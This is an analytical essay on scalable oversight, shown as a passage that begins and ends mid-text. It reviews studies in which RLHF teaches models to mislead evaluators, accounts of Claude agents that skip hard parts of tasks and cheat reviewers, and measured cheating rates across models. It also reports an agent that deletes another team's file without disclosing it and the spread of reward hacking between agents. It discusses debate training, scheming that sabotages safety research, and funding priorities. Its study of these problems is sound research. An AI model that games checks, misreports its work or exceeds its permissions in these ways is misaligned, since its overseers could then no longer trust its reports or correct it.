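The second reviewer would need help with the subtle flaws. If a critique model helped the reviewer catch 40% of them instead of 20%, about 7 changes in 100 would have a subtle flaw after ten rounds, instead of 56. Helping the reviewer catch 99% of obvious flaws instead of 90% would make no difference by then.

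Training can also change what reviewers run out of first. A reviewer might miss the rounding error because finding it takes two hours, or because it takes knowledge of how the company accounts for foreign currency. If training removes all the errors a hurried reader can find, more of the remaining ones may require that kind of knowledge, and reviewers of code could then run out of expertise before they run out of time.

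The example leaves out anything people learn after approval. Customers would complain about wrong invoices within weeks, and the developer could correct the training. It would take years for anyone to correct an adviser trained on a board's approval. A lack of feedback therefore lets the selection continue, which makes the other two shortages worse.

### What training did to evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on real evaluators. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) and had people judge the models' work from before and after training without knowing which was which.

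In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

For reading, the researchers tried one reward that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another that imitated general preferences from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, they had noticed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

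| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy.

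The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing, and they contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, much as the obvious flaws disappeared from the billing program. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

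The result for general chat preferences matters most for strategic advice. The people who supplied those preferences had not judged arguments about these passages, but training on their preferences still produced a model that misled other people about the passages. A model trained this way might therefore write misleading strategic memos even if the developer never asked a director to rate one.

The models were small even for 2024, and the programming result comes from a study with ten students that used a reward that only imitated evaluators. The time limits were also tight. Readers used their full three minutes, while the official answers came from people with no time limit, so longer reviews might have undone much of the damage. The experiment shows that training can worsen a shortage of time, but not whether it can create a shortage of expertise.

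The study by Wen and colleagues also gives a reason to be careful with planted errors. Other researchers had built a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity, and it was nearly perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Wen and colleagues found that a similar detector did little better than guessing on flawed programs produced by ordinary training, even after they tried to improve it.

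### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that training has had a similar effect on far larger models. Greenblatt's account dates from April 2026 and is mostly about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. His impression was that AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing the work, especially where checking is hard.

On large tasks, the systems tended to skip the harder parts, particularly where nobody could quickly tell whether they had finished. When Greenblatt asked directly whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically answered right away that they hadn't. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded leaving out the parts where a failure would be obvious.

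A second AI reviewing the work helped in straightforward cases. In others, misleading write-ups fooled it, and it was much more likely to miss cheating unless it was told what kind to look for. Runs that cheated sometimes looked better to the reviewer even though they achieved less. A developer who used such a reviewer to choose which runs to reinforce would be in the same position as the second billing reviewer, who approved subtly flawed work more often than sound work.

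Greenblatt acknowledges that many people, especially at AI companies, disagree and believe that current systems really do try to do what they should. Anthropic's reports on the two models gave a much better impression than Greenblatt's experience did. Greenblatt attributes part of the difference to unusual use, since long unsupervised runs on very difficult projects probably bring out the worst behaviour. Someone who works closely with the model on ordinary code would see much less of it. Both sides may therefore be describing their own experience accurately. If developers fix the faults that they and most of their customers notice, the remaining faults will be more common in unusual work.

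Some of the behaviour may also have a more innocent cause. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached the limit on how much text it could handle at once, which suggests it had learned to avoid that limit. Greenblatt doesn't think the models were intentionally sabotaging anything.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks about as hard to check as those in the account. But Greenblatt thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. If that forecast is right, coding will look better each year while strategic advice and conceptual research improve much less, and people's growing trust in AI coding may carry over to the other two.

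### How much models differ

By December 2026, some models rarely cheated in tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, one agent was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. These are some of the rates from the two sources:

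| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large for this uncertainty to explain. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce this kind of cheating, which counts against the idea that training inevitably makes it worse.

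Other tests give different rates, so the task can evidently matter as much as the model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs when it gave cybersecurity tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the news site CyberScoop, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers blamed training methods instead. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a much higher figure from the evaluation group METR, which found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding test.

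Gray Swan can also count only the cheating that its testers know how to recognise, which is the kind a developer would remove first. A rate of 0.8% is encouraging for agents doing ordinary tasks, but it is little evidence of whether the same model's physics derivations contain convenient approximations that a chemist would miss.

A lenient check on one task can lead agents to cheat on others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. The agents were then given a new problem with no earlier submissions to look at. On this problem, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat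 on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions on the first. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A company whose agents share their work across departments therefore can't assume that poor review in one department will harm only that department.

Selection can produce errors that reviewers miss even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. A model that did intend to deceive could choose errors that its reviewer was likely to miss, and the field with the weakest review might fail first while its records showed no problems. Greenblatt thinks that rewarding bad behaviour in training could eventually produce such models. Better monitoring would help, but Baum argues that it leaves the underlying incentive in place, and that a model might learn to follow safety rules only in situations that resemble its safety training.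 Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable test either. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules.

### Training a critic alongside the model

If training makes a fixed reviewer less reliable, one remedy is to train a critic at the same time. Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the reward.

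The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times and was not trained during the experiment. The solver's reward was r, the share of the eight votes in its favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which wrote a short critique before the judge voted and received a reward of 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

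With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the solutions got worse. The solver began to use authoritative language and declare problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had changed the judge.

With a critic, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts held roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but the solver's accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. That stability is more useful than the gain, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

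Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and the paper doesn't fully explain why. An experiment that used the correct answers to train the critic offers a clue. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. A critic that correctly identifies the alloy derivation as wrong would have the same difficulty persuading a chemist who can't follow the explanation.

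In preliminary tests, adding a critique model that did not train alongside the solver gave results about the same as using the judge alone, or worse. Having the judge compare two solutions also failed, and the solver learned to exploit that setup even faster.

Critics can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The paper concludes that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. It also cites a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

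More debate can partly make up for a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the solver learned to exploit it faster. Letting the solver answer the critique raised accuracy almost to what it was with the normal judge, although the critic often invented errors.

These were mathematics problems with answers a computer could check, and the judge was an AI closely related to the models it judged. According to the paper, a judge will probably have more trouble separating sound arguments from persuasive ones where no objective answer exists. The paper also doesn't establish exactly which kinds of exploitation debate prevents. The result supports debate training as a way to preserve a competent judge's accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence that debate would help a board evaluate a memo.

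### Whether every field needs critics now

Under the forecast, researchers would develop critics for coding first, then debate for science, and turn to strategic advice later. Training on reviewers' approval is a reason not to delay the later work. Once a developer trains this way in a field, the reviewers' past record there is a poor guide to how they will perform, and they are least likely to notice the failures that would show they need help. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI researchers will make errors human reviewers don't expect, which would be a similar reason to start early.

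This reason is weaker in some fields than in others. If a proof checker supplies the reward, what reviewers overlook in the code doesn't affect the model's training, though flaws may accumulate in whatever the specification leaves out. The billing engineer's approvals don't affect the model unless they reach the developer. Even if they never do, the developer may have trained the model on other people's approval of similar code, so the engineer could still get code with flaws that reviewers tend to miss.

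A critic is also useful only if it can find the flaw and the evaluator can confirm it. Both are often possible in coding. For the Brazilian memo, a critic trained to persuade the directors might learn to appeal to their prejudices as readily as the adviser did. The board could have critics immediately and still be unable to tell whether they helped.

On this account, when oversight starts to fail in a field depends less on when evaluators run short of what they need to judge the work than on how heavily developers train on their approval and how long mistakes take to show. Mistakes in strategic advice take a long time to show, so it could move from last in the order to first if developers began training AI advisers heavily on users' ratings, even before companies handed them any large decisions.

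A developer could check for this by repeating the 2024 experiment with a current model and specialist evaluators. Physicists could judge derivations from early and late in the model's training, on problems with well-checked answers, with some planted errors mixed in. If they caught the same share of planted errors in both sets but a smaller share of the model's own errors in the later one, training would have moved the model's errors to where the physicists weren't looking, and the physicists themselves would not have got worse at checking.

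## Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over

Researchers could run that experiment in physics because it has problems with well-checked answers. Strategy has hardly any, so a developer has to train an AI adviser mostly on other tasks and rely on the improvement carrying over. If it does, oversight of strategic advice may need little research of its own, because better training on code, mathematics and short-term forecasts would also produce better advice. If it doesn't, companies will trust AI systems more as they keep improving on checkable tasks, even though their strategic advice may be no better than before. Research on overseeing that advice would then be urgent.

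Skill and honesty would both have to carry over, and either could do so without the other. Most of the evidence so far is about skill. An adviser that was very good at strategy but honest only about things somebody might check would be more dangerous to the board than a mediocre one, because the directors would be more likely to follow its advice and less likely to notice what it left out.

### The case for transfer

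In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that models were already generalising substantially from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He compared this with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of mostly literary text and was poor at predicting other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for instance, it would continue the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression.

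Amodei expects reinforcement learning to develop in the same way. Developers began with competition mathematics, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. They don't need to cover every skill if a wide enough range of tasks produces general ability.

Patel objected that this emphasis on verification suggests the models don't really generalise, since people get good at tasks that are easy to verify and at tasks that are hard to verify. Amodei partly conceded the point. He gave a 90% chance that AI would match a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and attributed about half of his remaining doubt to work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

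Amodei gave no measurements of this transfer and has a commercial interest in it. The comparison with GPT-2 also covers only checkable tasks. Next-word predictions can be checked against any text, so training on more kinds of text meant training on more kinds of checkable task. That history is good evidence that skill spreads between checkable tasks, but not that it spreads to tasks that can't be checked.

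Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had made a more detailed argument about five years earlier, in a written exchange with Christiano about goals that are hard to measure. Ngo argued that a system with a detailed understanding of the world doesn't need trial and error on every new task. Developers can teach it to reason well on tasks with quick feedback, and it can then apply that reasoning to tasks where feedback takes years. People do something similar when they start an unfamiliar job and pick up its concepts from a few instructions. Developers could also train the system to follow a wide range of instructions, which isn't tied to any easily measured goal.

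Christiano agreed that skill might well extend to longer delays. Going from a month to two years is only a 24-fold increase, compared with a roughly 2.6-million-fold increase from a second to a month. But he saw a missing measurement as a different problem from a late one. A system rewarded for following instructions might learn to do what people want or what they would rate highly. The two differ only when the raters are mistaken, and the developer of the Brazilian memo would rarely discover their mistakes.

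Ngo replied that a model isn't very good at fooling people early in training, so it may learn the aim of following instructions first. People can also examine a system in use far more closely than any single training example. Ngo imagined academic disciplines studying the most powerful systems for years, and a system that had learned only to please its raters would have had no practice at fooling those researchers. Christiano expected developers to train systems to do well under this closer examination too. He regarded the question as open. His estimates of the chance that people could get a helpful kind of generalisation if they really tried ranged from a quarter to three quarters.

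Behavior learned in one domain can carry over to others, as when the model trained to write insecure code also misbehaved outside coding. That makes it more plausible that honesty learned in coding could carry over to memos, but a developer who accidentally rewards shortcuts in code might also get shortcuts in memos.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The performance gap recovered (PGR) quantifies part of this dispute. It measures weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. In the experiment, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, the weak model stands in for people and the strong one for an AI that knows more than they do.

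Suppose a small model judges whether changes to the billing program are correct and gets 70 out of 100 right. A larger model trained on the correct answers would get 90, which is the ceiling. If the small model's 30 mistakes have no pattern, the larger model can't learn them as a rule, and the simplest rule that fits the labels may be whether the change works. If the small model tends to approve anything with long comments, the larger one can learn to do that instead. How much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the larger model recovers depends on which of these it learns:

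| What the larger model mostly learns | Correct out of 100 | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the change works | 86 | (86 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.8 |
| A mixture of the two | 74 | (74 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.2 |
| How long the comments are | 66 | (66 − 70) / (90 − 70) = −0.2 |

A high PGR doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If the ceiling were 72%, a student that averaged 71.9% would have a PGR of 0.95 and still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. People's mistakes also often follow a pattern, such as a preference for a confident tone, which makes them harder for a student to avoid learning than random errors.

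### What held up outside the original setting

Wen and colleagues had Claude agents work on this problem, and the agents recovered almost the whole gap, but with small models. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The models' task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

One of the agents' methods estimates how much to trust each of the teacher's labels. It compares the label with the student's answer and checks whether that answer changes when the question is reworded. The student then trains on the corrected labels, and the improved student helps correct them again.

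Wen and colleagues tested the agents' best method and one other on mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which Anthropic notes was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

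The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which produced no clear gain, had a similar problem. It used the label-correcting method, but the preferences the team extracted from the model were too weak to correct the labels.

Two of the five trials outside the original task therefore failed, and the researchers could tell only because they had correct answers. The trials also went in the opposite direction from the one the board needs. The agents developed their methods on chat preferences, about which people can disagree, and the researchers then applied those methods to mathematics and code. A way of training models carried over, which is different from a model's skill or honesty carrying over.

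Anthropic hopes that if a weak-to-strong method worked across many domains, developers could use it to train automated researchers to judge fuzzier matters, such as how to scope a research project. That would help extend Leike's plan for automated research beyond work people can check, but someone would first have to show that the method works on such judgements.

### Training on stories and research plans

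Developers would depend less on transfer from checkable tasks if experts could judge enough hard-to-check work directly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much training a limited number of expert judgements could support. They trained one small model to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan the first experiment of an alignment research project. A much stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and gave each piece detailed criticism and a score.

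Training directly on the expert's scores took something like 100,000 judgements, far more than a human expert could supply. Ye and Benton therefore used a cheaper grader, based on the same model as the writer, to provide most of the rewards. They updated this grader with fresh criticism from the expert, either at regular intervals or when the expert's scores began to fall. PGR here is the share of the improvement from full expert training that the cheaper method achieved:

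| How the grader learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert criticism (the expert only showed when to stop) | 8% | 39% |
| A marking guide based on the criticism | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the criticism | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The first row has some bearing on transfer from checkable tasks, though the experiment didn't test it. Models of this kind have had a lot of training on mathematics and code. Even so, training them against their own judgement of stories and plans recovered less than half of the available improvement before further training made the work worse. They needed feedback on the fuzzy task itself to do much better.

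The form of the feedback also mattered. On the stories, a grader that learned only from the expert's scores became exploitable within 200 training steps of every update. A grader that learned only from the expert's written criticism did as well as one that learned from both.

This counts somewhat against relying on transfer, but it makes the alternative look better wherever experts can tell good work from bad. Cutting 100,000 judgements to a tenth still leaves 10,000, which would take a director about five working years at an hour per memo. Ye and Benton also studied only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method and a model in place of a human expert.

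The bigger problem for the board is that the expert's opinion counted as the truth. By that standard, an adviser could recover 100% of the gap by writing memos the directors preferred, even if the advice was unsound.

### How wide the gap is now

The gap Greenblatt describes between easily verified software tasks and other work is also relevant to honesty. The systems usually admitted to skipping parts of a job when asked, so they could evidently tell the truth about work that was hard to check, but training had not taught them to volunteer it.

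In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers leading AI agents produced.

The evaluation group METR has since added tasks that call for judgement to its own tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On METR's original, less open-ended tests, the length of task the best models could complete had been doubling every four months.

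Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam compared benchmark estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time with what OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. But real work also differs from benchmarks in other ways, such as having vaguer requests and more background that isn't written down, so failed transfer can explain only part of these ratios.

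The gap can also grow when a good deal of progress carries over. Suppose a system's score rises from 20 to 80 on checkable tasks and from 10 to 40 on fuzzy ones. The gap has grown from 10 points to 40, but the fuzzy score has quadrupled. If reviewers accept only work that scores at least 50, they will reject all the fuzzy work throughout and see no progress on it.

### Tasks that only look unverifiable

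In August 2026, a researcher in MATS, an AI safety training programme, showed how such a pass mark can hide progress. The researcher gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each to reproduce an experiment from the original paper on AI debate. In the experiment, two debaters take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and a simple judge decides after seeing six pixels.

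The researcher had listed 14 requirements for a correct program, and the number that the models met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. The ability seemed to arrive all at once because almost every attempt failed until GPT-5. Some of the later failures were close, such as those in which a missing minus sign made the debaters cooperate instead of compete.

The researcher concluded that a task can look unverifiable because current models do it badly. In 2023, the attempts were so poor that an automatic check would have found little difference between them, and people might have thought that such a check couldn't be used to train a model on the task. Once models wrote half-working programs, checking the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones.

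The Brazilian memo is a harder case for this argument. The board could write 14 requirements of its own, such as that the market figures match their sources, the arithmetic is right, and the memo describes import law correctly and compares the local partner with another option. An old model would fail most of these and newer ones would meet more, so the list could show progress, and a developer could train on it, long before a model could write a memo that any board would act on.

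Eventually, though, two memos would meet all 14 requirements, one recommending the partner and the other advising the company to stay out of Brazil, and the board couldn't use the list to tell which was right. A program that meets every requirement of the pixel experiment is correct because the researcher was working from a published design, but nobody has such a design for the decision about Brazil. Better models would make part of the memo checkable, but probably not the recommendation, which is what the board most needs to judge.

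Tasks can also become harder to check as models improve. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts largely reproduced the experiment, so the 14 requirements would be of little use for telling which of two even better models was ahead.

### Testing transfer without an answer key

Researchers can tell whether skill has carried over to a task only if they can score the task. If they can score it well, developers can train on that score directly and need transfer much less, so transfer matters most where it is hardest to measure. Narayanan makes a related point about science: people can see at once that they are producing more, but can tell only in retrospect whether a field has progressed, so they optimise for the wrong thing.

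One way round this is to treat a checkable field as though it were fuzzy. Researchers could reward a model only for mathematics and code, then test it on physics, law and old business decisions, using answers they had held back. If its performance declined only a little as the fields became fuzzier, that would be a reason to hope that progress carries over to strategy.

Researchers could test longer delays in a similar way, by training a model on forecasts that resolve within a month and scoring it on forecasts for one and three years ahead. To score those forecasts without waiting, they would need a model whose training text ended at least three years ago. Christiano thought it realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. That would be more than enough to detect a five-point difference between two models.

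Researchers would have to guard the held-back material. Wen and colleagues reserved unfamiliar or harder problems to catch methods that exploited quirks in their data, but in mathematics and coding such methods passed those tests too. In coding, for example, the agents learned to group programs by the model that had written them and work out which groups were more often correct. Limiting how often the agents could see their scores helped only when the limit was about ten views in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues recommend using entirely new datasets for the final test. Developers can spoil a test in the same way. If they try 20 models on the held-back business decisions and release the best, they have begun to select models for that test.

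Honesty may be easier to test than skill, because a memo can mislead people about facts that are easy to check. A tester could add to the company's files a letter in which the proposed partner admits losing its two largest customers, and see the same day whether the memo mentions the loss. The tester could also leave a known fault in a coding task and see whether the system's report mentions it.

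Suppose the system disclosed the fault in 96% of its coding reports and the letter in only 80% of its memos. About 61 reports and 61 memos would be enough to detect the difference, by the same calculation that gave 1,560 decisions for each adviser. The tester would need to check the logs to confirm that the system had opened the letter, since it might have missed it. A clear difference would suggest that honesty wasn't carrying over fully. Equal rates would be less informative, because the system might recognise a planted letter as a test, and a real adviser's worst omissions could concern facts that no tester knew about.

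## Whether the first limit deserves the most research

The urgency of research depends on when the shortage it addresses begins, how long the research takes, whether others will do it anyway, how much harm a failure would do, and whether anyone would notice and reverse it. The forecast order covers only the first of these. A fair test of whether an AI adviser's honesty in coding carries over to its memos could take years to build, but a funder who relies on that order might put it off because the first shortage is expected to be time to read code.

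### When the work has to start

Suppose a funder made the following forecasts in 2023. Code reviewers would run out of time in 2026, and a remedy would take a year to develop, mostly at software firms' expense. Evaluators of strategic advice would run out of feedback in 2029. A remedy for that would take five years, and hardly anyone was paying for one. To finish in time, research has to start by

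latest start = year the limit binds − years of research.

| | Limit binds | Research takes | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 2026 | 1 year | 2025 |
| Strategic advice | 2029 | 5 years | 2024 |

Research on strategic advice had to start a year earlier than research on code review, even though the shortage there would arrive three years later. The funder should have started with strategic advice, especially since firms would have paid for most of the code review work anyway.

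The result depends heavily on the assumption that research on strategic advice takes five years. If it took three, it could have started as late as 2026, and code review would have been more urgent. At four years, the two are equally urgent. Nobody knows how long it would take to find a reliable way of judging strategic advice, and with a guess of three to six years, either could be more urgent. Even at three years, code review would have come first only for the field as a whole. An outside funder might still have done more good by starting early on strategy, because firms were already paying for research on code review.

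By the end of 2026 both dates have passed, so the funder has to ask which delay costs more. A rough measure of what a grant achieves is

harm prevented = time saved × harm per year × share of harm that nobody would otherwise catch and reverse.

Suppose bad code does £600 million of harm a year and bad strategic advice does £200 million. Companies catch and reverse 80% of the harm from code but only 10% of the harm from advice. Firms already spend so much on code review that the grant brings a remedy forward by just one month, compared with a year for strategic advice. The grant then prevents £10 million of harm from code and £180 million from advice. If no firm were working on code review and the grant brought that remedy forward by a full year, the figure for code would rise to £120 million. These numbers are invented, and the last factor would be very hard to estimate because it consists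 largely of failures that nobody recorded.

AI could shorten the five years, as people who want it to automate alignment research could point out, but it can't speed up the wait for results. If AI made research three times faster from January 2027, five years' work would take 20 months and finish before 2029. But if three of the five years consisted of waiting to see how real decisions turned out, the research would still take three years and eight months, until September 2030. The parts that involve waiting should therefore start first. A funder could pay companies now to record the advice they get from AI and what their directors thought of it, so that researchers can later compare both with the results.

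The year a limit takes effect can also change. Carlsmith argues that holding back the development of more capable AI would remain extremely important even if AI did much of the alignment research, because the extra time is so valuable. On a smaller scale, if companies waited until 2031 to hand over large decisions to AI, researchers would gain as much time as if they had started two years earlier.

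### Whether companies will do it anyway

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect that companies will pay for much of this research. Developers need good evaluation to automate valuable work such as product design, business strategy and the search for cancer treatments. They also need it for their own work, because an AI's plan for building a more capable system may fail if the AI plays to the developer's misconceptions. Companies therefore have strong incentives to solve these problems, and Carlsmith thinks the solutions would plausibly carry over to alignment research.

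If that's right, the example's assumption that hardly anyone would pay for oversight of strategic advice was wrong. Companies would pay a great deal for an adviser they could trust.

But customers can pay for trustworthiness only if they can recognise it. A software firm will soon find out if a review tool wastes its engineers' time, and cancel the subscription. A board can't easily distinguish a tool that improves its judgement of memos from one that only makes it more confident, so the second might sell just as well. Carlsmith acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that results such as profits are slow and scarce. Commercial demand is therefore a better reason to let companies handle the shortage of reviewers' time than the shortage of feedback.

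Carlsmith also qualifies the argument. Mistakes in other industries may do less damage than a mistake in a safety case, so companies could settle for methods too unreliable for alignment. The solutions may also come too late. If AI begins to speed up AI research, companies may automate that first and turn to sciences such as biology only after most of the rapid progress has happened. Companies may also never learn to evaluate fuzzy work, and instead get it from much more powerful systems trained on measurable tasks, which would carry a greater risk of scheming.

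Carlsmith thinks the most important limit is that alignment research may be harder to evaluate than other sciences, because some of it is conceptual. Scheming further weakens the comparison with other sciences, because an AI that does honest work on a company's products could still sabotage the company's safety research. Evaluators in physics and biology have generally not had to deal with colleagues trying to make a project fail.

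*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. OpenAI's code reviewer is arguably an exception to the first claim, since it descends from CriticGPT and engineers use it every day. But commercial demand would produce a tool like this, because it saves engineers' time. There is no comparable record of a company deploying debate to help people judge work they don't understand.

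Companies may also have an oversight method and not use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A company could have the capacity to close this gap but choose not to because of the cost or delay.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a similar objection to Google DeepMind's safety case, which assumed that AI systems working inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as its employees do. The reviewers argue that productivity incentives favour weaker oversight, that people check less as they come to trust AI, and that review capacity is unlikely to keep up with the volume of output. AI systems might also write some of the monitoring and logging code later used to oversee them. The reviewers are arguing about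 what is likely to happen and did not measure what DeepMind's staff do, but the queues in code review make their point about capacity easy to believe.

Commercial pressure could even make the next shortage arrive sooner. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. If the billing engineer approves changes for three years by checking a critique model's warnings, she may no longer know the program well enough to notice what the model missed. By relieving its shortage of time, the firm would then have created a shortage of expertise, which is a reason not to treat the dates in the table as independent.

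### The case for today's limit

These worries about companies' habits also give researchers a reason to work on code review now. A company that skips oversight because it costs too much is more likely to adopt a cheaper method than a more powerful one, and people who worry about reviewers' time want to make each check cheaper.

Researchers can also learn from real users of code review tools. OpenAI's team favoured precision because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. An experiment with paid contractors would have hidden this problem, because they would have read every comment. Researchers who design oversight for boards have few such users to learn from, and could spend years on a method that directors would soon abandon.

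Researchers also get feedback faster in coding. If a team can test an idea on code in a month but has to wait three years for the results of a business decision, it gets 36 attempts in coding for each one in strategy. This is a large advantage because most research ideas fail.

Later work can then build on what succeeds. OpenAI's research on short programs with planted bugs led to a deployed reviewer in about a year and a half. Problems people can check could also help with problems they can't, if an AI's progress from easy to harder physics problems shows how it would do on the hardest. Carlsmith warns that such tests wouldn't work on a scheming AI, which could behave well on them to win people's trust.

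Finally, the shortage in code review already exists, while the date of 2029 is a guess. If there were only a 50% chance that companies would hand over their large decisions by then, the funder should halve the £180 million to £90 million. That is still nine times the figure for code, so uncertainty alone would not reverse the choice in this example.

The argument about building on earlier tools is the weakest of these. Methods for code review can rely on automatic tests, bug reports that arrive within weeks and general agreement about what counts as a bug. A method that depends on all of these will be little use to the board considering Brazil. Funders could ask applicants how their method would perform without the tests and bug reports, which researchers can already try on code. That would direct money to the coding research that is most useful in other fields and that software firms have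 the least reason to fund.

### How experts and funders rank the work

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the most detailed ranking. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated an average of about ten areas each from a list of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Seventy-six areas received enough ratings to be ranked.

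The experts scored an area's importance from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that solving it would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They scored its tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. These are the results for areas close to scalable oversight:

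| Area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
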